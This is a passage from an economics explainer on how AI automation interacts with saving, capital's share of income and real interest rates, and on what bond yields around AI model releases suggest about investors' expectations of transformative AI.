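*Saving for the Machines* (Fernández-Villaverde, 2026) models automation with and without a response from savers. According to EconoTimes' *Economist's Automation Model Puts Annual Growth at 11.7% or 2.2%* (2026), growth reaches 11.7 percent a year in one simulation where households choose the best saving plan. With the same path of technology but saving fixed at 23 percent, the model's US benchmark for 2025, growth is 2.2 percent. Ten years at these rates would triple output in the first case and raise it by about a quarter in the second.

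New technology can let machines do more kinds of work, but someone still has to build them, so saving could matter a great deal. Some rough arithmetic, separate from the model, illustrates this. If capital loses 5 percent of its value each year, saving 23 percent of output is enough for a capital stock worth 3.2 years of output to grow by 2.2 percent a year. For the same stock to grow by 11.7 percent a year, people would have to save about 53 percent of output.

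Saving that much would at first cut consumption from 77 to 47 percent of output, a drop of almost two fifths. If growth then jumped straight to 11.7 percent, consumption would overtake the low-saving path in between five and six years. If growth rose more slowly, catching up would take longer. GATE, the model of AI automation, includes a similar build-up, in which investment in computing lets AI take over more tasks and the extra output can pay for more computing. It also includes adjustment costs, which make rapid increases in investment expensive and so give people a reason to spread the cut in consumption over more years.

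Savers earn a higher return for this sacrifice. EconoTimes reports that in Fernández-Villaverde's model, the automation shock raises the ten-year real yield from 5.1 to 13.6 percent. Actual TIPS yields are far lower than either figure, so the size of the rise is a better guide than the level. By the Ramsey rule, a rise of 8.5 percentage points implies that annual consumption growth over the decade is 8.5 points faster if η is 1, but only 4.25 points faster if η is 2. The same yield is therefore consistent with quite different amounts of saving.

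η has its clearest effect in an economy where machines do all the work. The return on machines would not fall as they multiplied, because no shortage of workers would hold them back, and the growth rate would be whatever people chose. Suppose machines earn 12 percent a year after wear and tear of 5 percent, and δ is 2 percent.

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best growth rate | 10% | 6.7% | 5% | 3.3% |
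| Share of output saved, including replacements | 88% | 69% | 59% | 49% |

Even with η at 3, people should save about half of output. If they saved only 23 percent, they could not replace all the machines that wear out, and the economy would shrink by about 1 percent a year.

The simulations show that a forecast of 11.7 percent growth may already include a large rise in saving, so a household cannot treat it as a forecast of what will happen if everyone saves less. They do not show that such growth is likely. Moll and Imas note that even Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario.

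### Why capital's share of income matters

Fernández-Villaverde attributes the increase in saving mainly to the rise in capital's share of income. In the two-date economy, where that share was fixed at a third, good news about technology was a reason to save less if η was one or more, but a higher share can reverse this.

As before, people have 300 units today and would save 100 without any news. Now they learn that those 100 units will produce 300 units of output instead of 150. They also learn capital's share of that output. If that share is two thirds, a 1 percent rise in capital raises output by two thirds of a percent.

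| Capital's share of later output | Saving, η = 0.5 | Saving, η = 1 | Saving, η = 2 | η above which people should save less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (output arrives anyway) | 0 | 0 | 0 | any |
| One third | 114 | 89 | 71 | 0.72 |
| Two thirds | 182 | 125 | 93 | 1.64 |
| All | 233 | 150 | 104 | 2.24 |

In every row, people who save 100 units will be equally rich later. The rows differ only in how much an extra unit of saving adds, so moving down the table produces only a substitution effect. Once machines produce everything, people with any η in the ethical range of 1 to 2 should respond to the news by saving more, even though the news means they will be richer.

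People still want to smooth consumption. With η at 2 and capital receiving everything, an extra unit saved returns 3.5 units, yet people save only 4 percent more than they would have without the news. Smoothing matters more as growth gets larger. Suppose that 100 units of saving will produce 1,500 units, ten times as much as without the news. The threshold for η is then 1.15 if capital's share is two thirds and 1.34 if capital receives everything. With η at 2 and capital receiving everything, people should now save 61 units and consume 239, a fifth more than without the news. If all 1,500 units were going to arrive regardless of saving, they should consume the whole 300.

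So a moderate gain that comes through machines is mostly a reason to save. An enormous gain can still justify consuming more now, but only if η is clearly above one, and the best increase in consumption is far smaller than it would be if the growth didn't depend on saving.

Capital's share also affects what a society should do once growth has sped up. When growth jumped from 2 to 10 percent with the share fixed at a third and η at 1, people had far more capital than they wanted. If automation also raises the share to two thirds, they want capital worth about 3.9 years of output, slightly more than they own, so they have no excess to consume. Their long-run saving rate is about 59 percent, up from 26 percent before growth sped up. With η at 2, people own 3 years' worth of capital but want only 2.5, so they could still consume more for a short time. After that they should save 37 percent of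 output, compared with 21 percent before growth sped up.

### One saver and everyone together

A single household is too small to change the growth rate. Even if growth depends entirely on total saving, the household can take growth as given and ask only whether the return on its own saving is high enough. A planner who chooses for everyone has to count the growth lost when people save less. Households may therefore save too little, since each ignores its effect on growth.

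That does not follow if savers receive the full return on what they save. Suppose 100 million households each save $10,000 less, so that the economy has $1 trillion less capital, and capital earns 13.6 percent. Output is then about $136 billion a year lower, or $1,360 per household. But a household that was the only one to cut its saving would also lose $1,360 a year. Each household therefore already counted the damage to growth when it compared the return on saving with the value of consuming now. The essay *Capital in the 22nd Century* similarly notes that an owner who saves more raises the growth of the total capital stock. If machines still need workers, scarcer capital also earns more, which gives people a reason to save again. With fully automated production, this effect disappears, because the return no longer depends on how many machines there are.

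Households and planners reach different answers when part of the return goes to someone other than the saver. Suppose capital earns 13.6 percent, but a quarter of that goes to taxpayers and to firms that copy what the investor's firm has learned. The saver keeps 10.2 percent. If consumption grows by 8 percent a year, η is 1.5 and there is no pure time preference, saving more is worthwhile only if it returns more than 12 percent. The household should therefore consume more, but a planner would count the full 13.6 percent and want it to save more.

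In the extreme case, a government would take all the income from machines and pay it out as an equal dividend to 100 million households. A household that paid for a machine would then get back one hundred-millionth of what the machine earned, so each household would do best to consume its income and wait for the dividend. If every household did so, nobody would build the machines and there would be no dividend, so the argument for consuming more now would undermine itself. A government could avoid this by taxing only part of the return, or by using some of the tax to build machines itself.

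The private return to saving can also exceed the social return. If people save mainly to secure a larger share of wealth that will exist anyway, such as scarce land or a stake in a company that is already fully funded, part of their return comes at other people's expense. A planner would then want them to save less than they do.

### Who pays for the machines?

The people who save most today may not be those who receive AI's income. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, ask when automation can continue without workers' saving. In their model, firms combine ordinary capital, human labour and "artificial labour", which does the work of people but which investors can own and multiply like machines. Capital owners, workers and owners of artificial labour each save a fixed share of their income. "Breakaway" occurs when saving from the income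 on capital and artificial labour is enough to maintain the machines and continue automation.

Suppose, for illustration, that continued automation costs 30 percent of output a year. Owners receive 60 percent of income and save 40 percent of it, which provides 24 percent of output. Workers receive the other 40 percent of income and save 15 percent of it, which provides the remaining 6 percent. If automation raises the owners' share of income to 75 percent, they can pay for all of it themselves. Before that point, workers who consume more in anticipation of AI wealth would slow its arrival. Afterwards, growth no longer depends on workers' saving, though it still depends on the owners'. If the owners also expected to be rich and saved only 35 percent of their income, they would need an 86 percent share to fund automation alone. With a 60 percent share, total saving would be 27 percent of output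 and automation would slow down.

Edhan and Hellman hold each group's saving rate fixed, so their model cannot show whether owners would respond this way. They do find that more automation can help the economy reach and sustain breakaway even when it lowers total output, because it shifts income towards the sources that finance breakaway. An economy could therefore save enough to build ever more machines without its people getting richer, and they would then have no reason to consume more now.

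The shift from wages to capital income raises saving in Fernández-Villaverde's model, but in *Robots Are Us* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, 2015), lower wages reduce saving and investment despite a higher interest rate, and output can fall in the long run. This can happen when people save out of their wages while young and consume everything in retirement. If η is 1 and they have no retirement income except their savings, they save the same share of their wages at any interest rate, so a 20 percent cut in wages reduces their saving by 20 percent. The higher interest goes to retired people, who spend it. Whether AI generates the saving that growth requires therefore depends heavily on whether the owners of capital reinvest their income or spend it.

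*Uneven Growth* (2022) describes an intermediate case, in which people save more but the return stays permanently higher. In a textbook economy without long-run growth, people respond to a higher return by building capital until the return falls back to δ. In this model, the return stays above δ because some families lose their fortunes each year. The long-run return is δ + pηα, where p is the yearly chance of such a loss and α is capital's share of income after wear and tear. This is the Ramsey rule with growth replaced by pα, the rate at which surviving owners' consumption rises. If p is 4 percent and η is 2, an increase in capital's share from 30 to 50 percent raises the return from 2.4 to 4 percentage points above δ. The gap between the return and δ is larger when η is higher, because people who want smooth consumption need a bigger reward to keep building wealth.

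The shift towards capital takes income from people who own none. In Fernández-Villaverde's benchmark calculation, households living hand to mouth suffer a loss equivalent to two fifths to two thirds of their consumption, according to EconoTimes. He estimates that temporarily keeping their consumption on trend would cost at most a fifth of GDP. At first, this spending would use output that could otherwise be invested in machines. If GDP grew by 11.7 percent a year and the payments by 2.2 percent, their cost would fall from 20 to about 8 percent of GDP within ten years. A utilitarian would have good reason to support the payments even if they slowed growth somewhat, since the money would go to people who had lost about half their consumption.

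### Can too little consumption also slow growth?

All these calculations assume that whatever people do not consume is invested in machines. In practice, saving and investing are decided by different people, and firms build factories only if they expect to sell the output. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, argue that automation raises the amount an economy can produce but lowers workers' share of income. Since workers spend a large part of what they earn, total spending may fall and the economy may go into a slump. A smaller consumer market could also discourage innovation, because a new product earns less when fewer people can afford it.

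In such a slump, an extra $1,000 of saving may not lead to $1,000 of extra machines. Shops sell less, firms see no need to expand, and some workers and equipment stand idle. Extra consumption would put them back to work without taking anything away from data centres, and might encourage firms to invest. The self-undermining objection then fails, because consumption and investment can rise together.

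But this argument assumes unused capacity, so it holds only while the slump lasts. Fornaro and Wolf find that a central bank can turn the slump into a boom with expansionary policy, although AI makes it harder in the short run to keep both inflation and unemployment low. A fall in consumer spending also need not leave output unsold if investment rises fast enough, because firms can sell machines to one another. When builders, electricians and chip factories are already fully employed, as they may be during a rush to build data centres, households that consume more will again compete with AI companies for workers and materials.

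## Would expected explosive growth push interest rates up?

An economy that already produces all it can cannot satisfy both households that want to consume more and companies that want to build more. The interest rate then rises until some households wait and some companies build less. Interest rates may therefore reflect what investors expect. If investors foresaw explosive growth, they would want to spend some of their future wealth early, and long-term real interest rates should already be high.

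Suppose everyone has 100 units now and expects 200 later, and nobody can store or invest anything. At an interest rate of zero, everyone would want to borrow 50 units and consume 150 at each date, but nobody would want to lend. The rate has to rise until people are content to consume 100 now and 200 later. Without pure time preference, the exact Ramsey rule gives 1 + r = 2^η, so for each unit borrowed now, borrowers must repay about 1.4 units later if η is 0.5, two if η is 1, and four if η is 2.

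Expected growth raises the interest rate for any η above zero, because the rate must be high enough to stop people from borrowing against growth they already expect. The value of η determines only how high the rate must be. Whether η is above or below one matters for how much a saver should consume after the return goes up.

In a real economy, companies borrow too. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) quotes a speech by Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, who expects AI to raise rates because businesses would invest heavily to use the technology and households might save less in expectation of higher wages. The economist Basil Halperin thinks the first effect has probably begun. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), he points to a single Meta bond issue of about $27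 billion as an example of how much companies are borrowing to build data centres.

### The argument from low interest rates

In January 2023, Chow and colleagues, including Halperin, used this reasoning to infer what investors believe about AI. They have since developed their argument, set out below, into a paper with a 2026 version.

1. If investors expected transformative AI within the life of a long-term bond, they would expect to be either much richer by then or dead.
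2. Either prospect would lead them to save less or borrow more, which would raise long-term real interest rates.
3. Long-term real rates were low.
4. So investors either did not expect transformative AI soon or were badly wrong.

The 30-year US real yield averaged 0.7 percent in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6 percent. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4 percent. Buyers agreed to get back roughly £30, at constant prices, for every £100 they lent. People who expected to be many times richer by the 2070s would have had little reason to accept this.

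Expecting extinction could raise interest rates because a saver who dies cannot spend the savings. Chow and colleagues imagine someone who sees a 50 percent chance that humanity will be extinct next year and otherwise expects an unchanged income. If this person borrows $10 at zero interest, the expected repayment is only $5. Borrowing would remain attractive until the interest rate reached 100 percent.

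In the Ramsey rule, a small yearly risk of extinction works like an equal increase in δ. With η at 1 and δ at 1 percent, a real rate of 6 percent could therefore mean that people expect growth of 5 percent a year. It could also mean that they expect growth of 2 percent and a 3 percent yearly risk of extinction, which adds up to a 60 percent risk over 30 years. A low rate is evidence against both prospects, but a high rate cannot tell them apart. (A disaster that leaves survivors has the opposite effect, through precautionary saving.)

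The evidence that people save less when they expect to die sooner is mostly about individuals. When a new AIDS therapy raised life expectancy in Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These cases support this link, but they cannot show how far interest rates would rise if everyone faced the same risk at once.

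Chow and colleagues find the same positive link between expected growth and interest rates in models with a single typical household, models where people cannot insure against losing income, and models with overlapping generations. Rates can rise even if households never look ahead, as long as professional investors do. The exceptions are cases where growth does not lower marginal utility, for example because new goods keep appearing.

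### What a 20 percent chance does to a bond

Explosive growth is uncertain, which changes the test a great deal. Let η be 1 and δ be 1 percent, with all rates compounding continuously. If consumption is certain to grow by 2 percent a year forever, the safe rate is 3 percent, and a bond that pays $100 in 30 years costs $40.66 today.

If everyone knows that growth will jump to 30 percent in ten years and stay there, average growth over the bond's life is 20.7 percent. The yield is then 21.7 percent, and the bond costs 15 cents. Its owner will receive the $100 when consumption is about 500 times what it is now, so the payment is worth almost nothing to them.

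Now let the chance of this boom be 20 percent.

1. There is an 80 percent chance that the boom does not come, in which case the bond is worth $40.66. This adds $32.53 to its price.
2. There is a 20 percent chance that it does come, in which case the bond is worth 15 cents. This adds 3 cents.
3. The bond therefore costs $32.56, which is a yield of 3.7 percent.

| Chance of the boom | Price of the bond | Yield per year |
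|---|---|---|
| 0% | $40.66 | 3.0% |
| 20% | $32.56 | 3.7% |
| 50% | $20.40 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $4.20 | 10.6% |
| 100% | $0.15 | 21.7% |

With a 20 percent chance of the boom, expected growth over the 30 years is 5.7 percent a year. Putting that average into the Ramsey rule gives a yield of 6.7 percent. This is 3 percentage points too high, because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the case in which people stay relatively poor.

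For the same reason, the yield is a poor guide to how large the boom would be. If growth would jump to 10 percent instead of 30, a 20 percent chance of it would still raise the yield to 3.6 percent. The increase also depends little on η. The yield goes from 2.0 to 2.7 percent if η is 0.5, and from 5.0 to 5.7 percent if η is 2. If the boom were certain, however, the yield would rise to 11 percent in the first case and 42 percent in the second.

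A chance p of such a boom raises the yield on a T-year bond by approximately −ln(1 − p)/T. But the yield on a ten-year bond in this example would stay at 3 percent even if the boom were certain, because the bond pays out just as the boom begins.

### The model run on published AI timelines

Chow and colleagues made a similar calculation using forecasts by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which were widely used at the time. They assumed that the yearly chance of transformative AI was 2 percent until 2030, 3 percent through 2036 and 4 percent through 2052. They also assumed that its arrival would bring a 15 percent chance of extinction and an 85 percent chance that growth would jump to 30 percent, and that growth would be 1.8 percent until then. With η at 1 and δ at 1 percent, the model predicts a 30-year real rate of 5.9 percent, compared with 2.8 percent if transformative AI were impossible.

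They also tried shorter and longer timelines.

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 (close to Cotra's forecast) | 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

The approximation explains most of these results. Cotra's yearly probabilities imply a 37 percent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by 2052, so the approximation gives a rise of −ln(0.37)/30, or 3.3 percentage points, slightly more than the rise in the model. It also explains why the predicted rate hardly depends on the kind of AI. A bond is worth almost nothing to people whose economy has been growing by 30 percent a year, so the rate is only slightly higher if they expect to be dead, when it would be worth nothing. When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of extinction, given transformative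 AI, from zero to 100 percent, the predicted rate rose only from 5.8 to 6.3 percent.

Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were decisively rejecting transformative AI within ten years. Their numbers support this if it means that investors did not think such AI was likely. But they are much weaker evidence against a 10 or 20 percent chance of it by 2043, which would have raised the rate by about one percentage point or less. The US 30-year real yield rose by 2 points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were more plausible causes than AI.

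By 31 March 2026, the 30-year real yield was 2.75 percent. Halperin told the Mercatus Center that this was the highest in 20 or 25 years but far below what investors would demand if they expected 30 percent growth. He added that 5 percent growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

A more precise estimate would require knowing what the yield would be without AI. If it would be 2 percent, a yield of 2.75 percent implies about a 20 percent chance of explosive growth or extinction well before the bond matures. If it would be 1 percent, the implied chance is about 41 percent, and if it would be 2.75 percent, the implied chance is zero.

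### Do real interest rates follow growth?

Past data might show whether investors' growth expectations affect real rates. Chow and colleagues began with inflation-linked bonds, because their yields measure real rates directly. They compared yields at the end of each year with economic growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years in the United States (from 1999), Britain (from 1985), Australia (from 1995) and Canada (from 1991). Growth was generally higher after years with high real rates. Based on a line fitted to the ten-year data, the US real rate of 1.6 percent at the end of 2022 predicts growth of 2.6 percent a year, and the British rate of −0.2 percent predicts 0.7 percent.

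The data contain fewer independent observations than data points. The American series has only two ten-year periods that do not overlap, and growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together. Real rates and growth also both declined over these decades while populations aged, and aging could have lowered both without either affecting the other.

Chow and colleagues' second test uses what forecasters expected instead of what happened later. The firm Consensus Economics regularly asks professional forecasters about the next ten years, and its surveys cover 89 countries over about three decades. Chow and colleagues adjusted the interest rates on ordinary government bonds for the risk of default, subtracted forecast inflation, and compared the resulting real rates with forecast growth. They also compared forecast growth with the rates on inflation-linked bonds where these existed.

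When forecast growth was one percentage point higher, the real rate was about 0.6 points higher on inflation-linked bonds but only about 0.2 points higher on ordinary bonds. In comparisons of changes over time, which remove fixed differences between countries, a one-point rise in forecast growth went with a rise in the real rate of 0.2 to 1 point, averaging 0.53.

In the simplest theory, this slope is η. A value of 0.53 is far below the estimates from mortgages and wealth taxes, although errors in measuring expected growth would push the slope towards zero. If 0.53 is accurate, a rise from 2 to 30 percent in growth expected with certainty would still raise real rates by about 15 points, which would be impossible to overlook, compared with 28 points if η were 1.

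However, growth forecasts explain no more than 10 percent of the variation in real rates in any of the comparisons over time. The main results also exclude observations with unusually large changes, including revisions of more than half a point in forecast growth between surveys. The slopes stay positive when Chow and colleagues include these observations, but the estimates still come mostly from small revisions. Investors who came to expect explosive growth would be making a revision about fifty times as large.

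Neither test rules out that something else moved both forecasts and interest rates. Chow and colleagues planned to address this with a third test based on patents. Investors' reactions to a new patent show how valuable they think it is, so a run of valuable patents could raise growth expectations for reasons unrelated to monetary policy or government debt. In the 2023 paper, the section on patents contains only the words "In progress". A version dated December 2024, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, states in its abstract that higher growth expectations cause higher real rates, based on cross-country data.

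### Studies that find little or no link

Several long historical studies reach a different conclusion. In 2016 James Hamilton and three co-authors examined data from the nineteenth century onward and found the link between trend growth and the equilibrium real rate much weaker than economists commonly believed. Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* (2026) uses one of their graphs to question a claim by Stephen Miran, a former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, that expected growth explains today's high real rates.

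In 2017 Claudio Borio and colleagues compared real rates with growth, demography and other influences on saving and investment in 19 countries since 1870. Some relationships fitted the theory over the most recent 30 years but not over the whole period. Lasting changes in real rates coincided instead with changes in monetary regime. Two years later, Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West compared American real rates with more than 20 possible causes, mostly from 1890 to 2016. Real rates moved with the age of the population roughly as theory predicts, but they were not higher when productivity grew faster. In 2024 Kenneth Rogoff and two co-authors found a steady decline in real rates over seven centuries that neither productivity nor demography convincingly explains. Rates fell even though growth was far faster in the last two centuries than in the first five.

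Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure real rates. Before inflation-linked bonds existed, nobody could observe a long-term real rate directly, so historical studies have to estimate the inflation that lenders expected. Chow and colleagues object that Lunsford and West, among others, estimate this by extrapolating from past inflation. In September 2023, for example, American inflation was 3.7 percent, but professional forecasters expected 2.7 percent for the following year. Using the past figure would have put the real rate one percentage point too low. With real rates rising about half a point for each point of expected growth, that error is as large as the effect of a two-point change in expected growth.

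Old bonds also carried a risk that the government would default. In a historical series by Paul Schmelzing, one of Rogoff's co-authors, real rates rise sharply during the Napoleonic Wars, and Chow and colleagues suspect this is because lenders feared default. If governments became more trustworthy over the centuries while growth increased, falling default risk could hide a positive effect of growth on rates.

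Causation can also run in the opposite direction over short periods. When a central bank sets rates higher than the economy can bear, people spend less and growth slows. High rates then coincide with low growth for a few years, even if high expected growth raises rates over decades. Studies that mix these two effects can find a weak or negative link between growth and rates.

These objections make the historical evidence less convincing, but the findings of Borio and colleagues also weaken the case for a positive link. They found that the relationships looked most like the theory in recent decades, the only period for which inflation-linked bonds are available. The positive result could therefore come from the better measurement these bonds allow or from the unusual period, and we cannot easily tell which.

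The dispute concerns changes in growth of a few percentage points, and other causes can easily outweigh their effect. Christensen and Rudebusch list several causes that economists have used to explain the fall in real rates before 2020, including ageing populations, cheaper capital goods and heavy saving in emerging economies. None of these would plausibly cancel a rise of 15 or 28 points. But no country in the data has expected growth of 30 percent, so the prediction for that case comes from the theory. Chow and colleagues suggest studying China and the fast-growing East Asian economies, where growth varied more, but reliable real rates are hard to find there.

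### The risk-free rate puzzle

The theory also overpredicts the ordinary level of safe interest rates. Gollier's figures for ordinary fluctuations, with δ raised to 1 percent, imply a rate of 4.8 percent, but the historical average is about 1 percent. Philippe Weil named this gap the risk-free rate puzzle in 1989. The standard model needs a high η to explain returns on shares, and this raises the predicted safe rate further.

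Separating risk aversion from η lowers the predicted safe rate to about 1.6 percent if risk aversion is 10 and η is two thirds, as Bansal and Yaron assumed. But most studies of household behaviour find a much higher η. Other proposed solutions keep a higher η and add reasons to hold safe bonds, such as the fear of rare economic disasters or of losing a job. Banks and pension funds also value safe bonds for purposes other than saving.

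The puzzle limits what we can learn from the level of interest rates. The model of Chow and colleagues gives a 30-year real rate of 2.8 percent without AI, while the actual rate, with whatever AI expectations investors had, was 1.6 percent. The error is therefore at least 1.2 percentage points, which is more than the effect of a 20 percent chance of transformative AI by 2043. Taken literally, the model would imply that investors thought AI would make them poorer.

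Chow and colleagues respond that the difference between two predictions is more reliable than either prediction alone. Some models support this claim. For example, when people cannot insure against losing their income, the Ramsey rule can become r = δ + ηg − x, where x is the effect of their extra caution. If x stays the same, a rise in expected growth raises the rate by as much as it would under the standard rule.

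But AI may increase x. Suppose η is 1 and investors expect growth to be two points higher, while many workers start to fear that machines will take their jobs. If the workers' extra saving lowers the rate by two points, bond yields won't change even though everyone expects faster growth. In the model that Marginal Revolution excerpted, AI lowers the safe rate, and bond yields fall slightly at every maturity. So a low real rate is good evidence against an expected boom only if most people with savings expect to share in it.

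### Why share prices are harder to read

Although companies would earn more in a boom, good news about growth lowers share prices if η is above one and raises them if η is below one, as with the asset prices calculated earlier. Share prices may therefore be no better a guide than interest rates. With steady and certain growth, a claim to all future consumption is worth 1/[δ + (η − 1)g] times a year's consumption. The table sets δ at 2 percent.

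| Growth of consumption per year | η = 2 | η = 1 | η = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25 | 50 | 62.5 |
| 5% | 14 | 50 | 100 |

If η is 2, news of faster growth that raises real rates by six percentage points also cuts the value of the economy's wealth by more than two fifths. If η is 0.8, the same news raises that value by 60 percent. An observer who doesn't know η therefore cannot tell whether a stock market boom means that investors expect faster growth. At 30 percent growth, the formula gives a price of about three years' consumption if η is 2, and no finite price if η is 0.8.

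However, shares are a claim to profits, and AI could raise profits at the expense of wages. With η at 2, if shares were priced at 14 times yearly payments instead of 25, an immediate 75 percent rise in payments would leave share prices unchanged. Share prices could therefore rise because owners expect a larger portion of income, even if the economy grows no faster.

Chow and colleagues give more reasons for caution. Shares become worthless if AI kills everyone, so fear of extinction lowers their prices while hope of profits raises them. A government might nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or the company might have promised to give away its largest profits. The company that benefits most may not yet be publicly traded.

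### Could investors simply be wrong?

Chow and colleagues' main reason for trusting the bond market is that investors could profit so much from its mistakes. In early 2023 private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds. A rise of three percentage points in interest rates would have reduced the value of those bonds by about 12 percent, or $2 trillion, with slightly more than half of the loss on bonds with more than ten years to run. Anyone who foresaw such a rise could have profited by betting against those bonds.

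Market prices have sometimes reflected secret information. After the first hydrogen bomb tests became public in 1954, the share prices of lithium producers rose by 461 percent, while those of radioactive metal producers stayed flat. The economist Armen Alchian correctly inferred from this that the secret fuel was lithium. But people who knew about lithium could profit within months, while someone betting on interest rates 30 years ahead may have to wait many years for others to agree.

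One reader of the 2023 essay by Chow and colleagues objected that traders probably had no estimate for transformative AI, so prices could not reflect one. Another noted that the trading firm Jane Street does not make bets on interest rates that might take years to pay off. These objections are somewhat weaker now that AI dominates financial news, but investors may still think carefully about which companies will profit from AI without asking how rich everyone will be in 2050.

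Even investors who expect explosive growth have limited reason to bet on it, despite the trillions of dollars they could win. If the boom comes before other investors change their minds, the winnings arrive when everyone is already rich and an extra dollar adds little to well-being, and if AI kills everyone first, there are no winnings. Borrowing to consume now avoids this problem because it does not depend on other investors changing their minds, but few people can borrow large sums at the government's interest rate. The bond market therefore mostly reflects the expectations of people who are already wealthy.

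## What have bond markets shown since 2022?

At the end of 2022, a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT, investors could earn about 1.6 percent a year above inflation by lending to the US government for 10 or 30 years. This return, called the real yield, had risen to 2.75 percent on 30-year bonds by the end of March 2026, and it reached 2.95 percent on 10-year bonds on 3 December.

The Ramsey rule, rearranged as g = (r − δ)/η, converts the ten-year yields into forecasts of consumption growth. The table uses a δ of 1 percent.

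| Ten-year real yield | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6% (end of 2022) | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 2.95% (3 December 2026) | 2.0% | 1.3% | 1.0% |

On this reading, investors expected near-stagnation in 2022 and expect ordinary growth at most today. The 2022 forecast is hard to believe. The low yield that year more likely reflects the risk-free rate puzzle, which is that the rule generally predicts higher safe rates than investors require. If the puzzle affects both dates equally, the change in the yield is a better guide to expected growth than its level. A rise of 1.35 points would mean that expected growth rose by 1.35 points if η is 1, or by about 0.7 points if η is 2.

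But yields also rise for reasons unrelated to growth, and inflation, monetary policy and government borrowing were all changing during these years. The timing also gives little support to an explanation based on AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives a 30-year real rate of 1.6 percent for 10 May 2023, about the same as at the end of 2022, although OpenAI had released GPT-4 in between. To separate the effect of AI from that of other causes, economists have studied how yields move when news about AI arrives.

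### Thirty model releases

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) treat each major AI model release as a news event. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025 for models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They chose government bonds because the payments are fixed, so prices mostly reflect how much investors value future money, while share prices also depend on expected profits.

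Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before a release, perhaps because some outside testers had early access, and lasted at least six weeks after it. If better AI models make investors expect faster growth, the Ramsey rule predicts that yields should rise.

A release can also disappoint. Andrews and Farboodi separated good news from bad using the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast future events. The forecast date moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell clearly around the 17, but the changes around the other 13 were small enough to be due to chance.

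They checked this with two main tests. The first draws random dates from the same calendar years, 5,000 times over, and counts how often yields change as much around those dates as around the real ones. The second keeps the release dates and shifts the record of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. The table shows the p-values, which are roughly the probability of seeing a change this large if releases had no effect. Researchers usually want a value below 0.05. These p-values are already adjusted for the number of bonds tested, since testing more bonds makes it more likely that at least one shows a large change by chance.

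| Releases | Test | 15 trading days either side | 30 trading days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 that moved forecasts earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| 13 that moved forecasts later | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

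The evidence is good for the shorter period and much weaker for the longer one. The second test excludes releases after 7 July 2025 because it needs 199 trading days of later data. A third test shows the same difference between the periods. In the shorter period, yields tended to fall more when the forecast date moved earlier by a larger amount, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year TIPS. In the longer period, the correlation is too weak to distinguish from chance.

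Thirty dates is a small sample. The result holds if any one date is removed, but removing certain sets of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. One of the dates, 14 March 2023, came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi also controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the fall in long-term yields remained significant. However, the share price of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several AI companies use, mostly moved as it did on random dates. If investors were learning something important about AI, Nvidia's share price should have been one of the first to react.

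### Open models and closed models

The pattern changes when the sample includes more open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, examined 47 models, 23 open and 24 closed. Yields fell around the median closed release and rose around the median open one, by roughly 0.1 percentage points in each case. Across all 47, the change was close to zero. The pattern was similar but weaker for inflation-linked bonds, and in some tests the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields.

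Forecasts of general AI moved by similar amounts around open and closed model releases. If yields were responding only to the pace of AI progress, they should have moved in the same direction around both. Björkegren also found no meaningful difference between stronger and weaker models or, among open models, between those made by Chinese companies and others. Investors may think that closed models enrich a few companies while open ones spread the gains, or that open models will lead more firms to borrow to buy their own computers. The release dates may also have coincided with other market movements.

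Andrews and Farboodi also added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. Yields still fell around the releases that moved forecasts to earlier dates, but the result was less statistically significant. Their main finding is therefore best supported for closed models from the leading American companies.

### What would the fall mean for growth?

Andrews and Farboodi first interpret their result with a model in which everyone shares in the economy's consumption. They use the real interest rates that bond prices imply for loans starting ten years later, assuming that AI will have begun to affect long-run growth by then. Around an average release, these rates fell by 0.098 points relative to other dates. Under the Ramsey rule with η at 2, this implies a fall of 0.049 points in expected yearly consumption growth.

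The same fall could instead mean that investors saw a smaller chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. To account for the fall, the yearly chance would have to drop by 0.098 points per release. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a lower chance would raise the prices of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds in the same proportion, but at long maturities ordinary bonds gained more.

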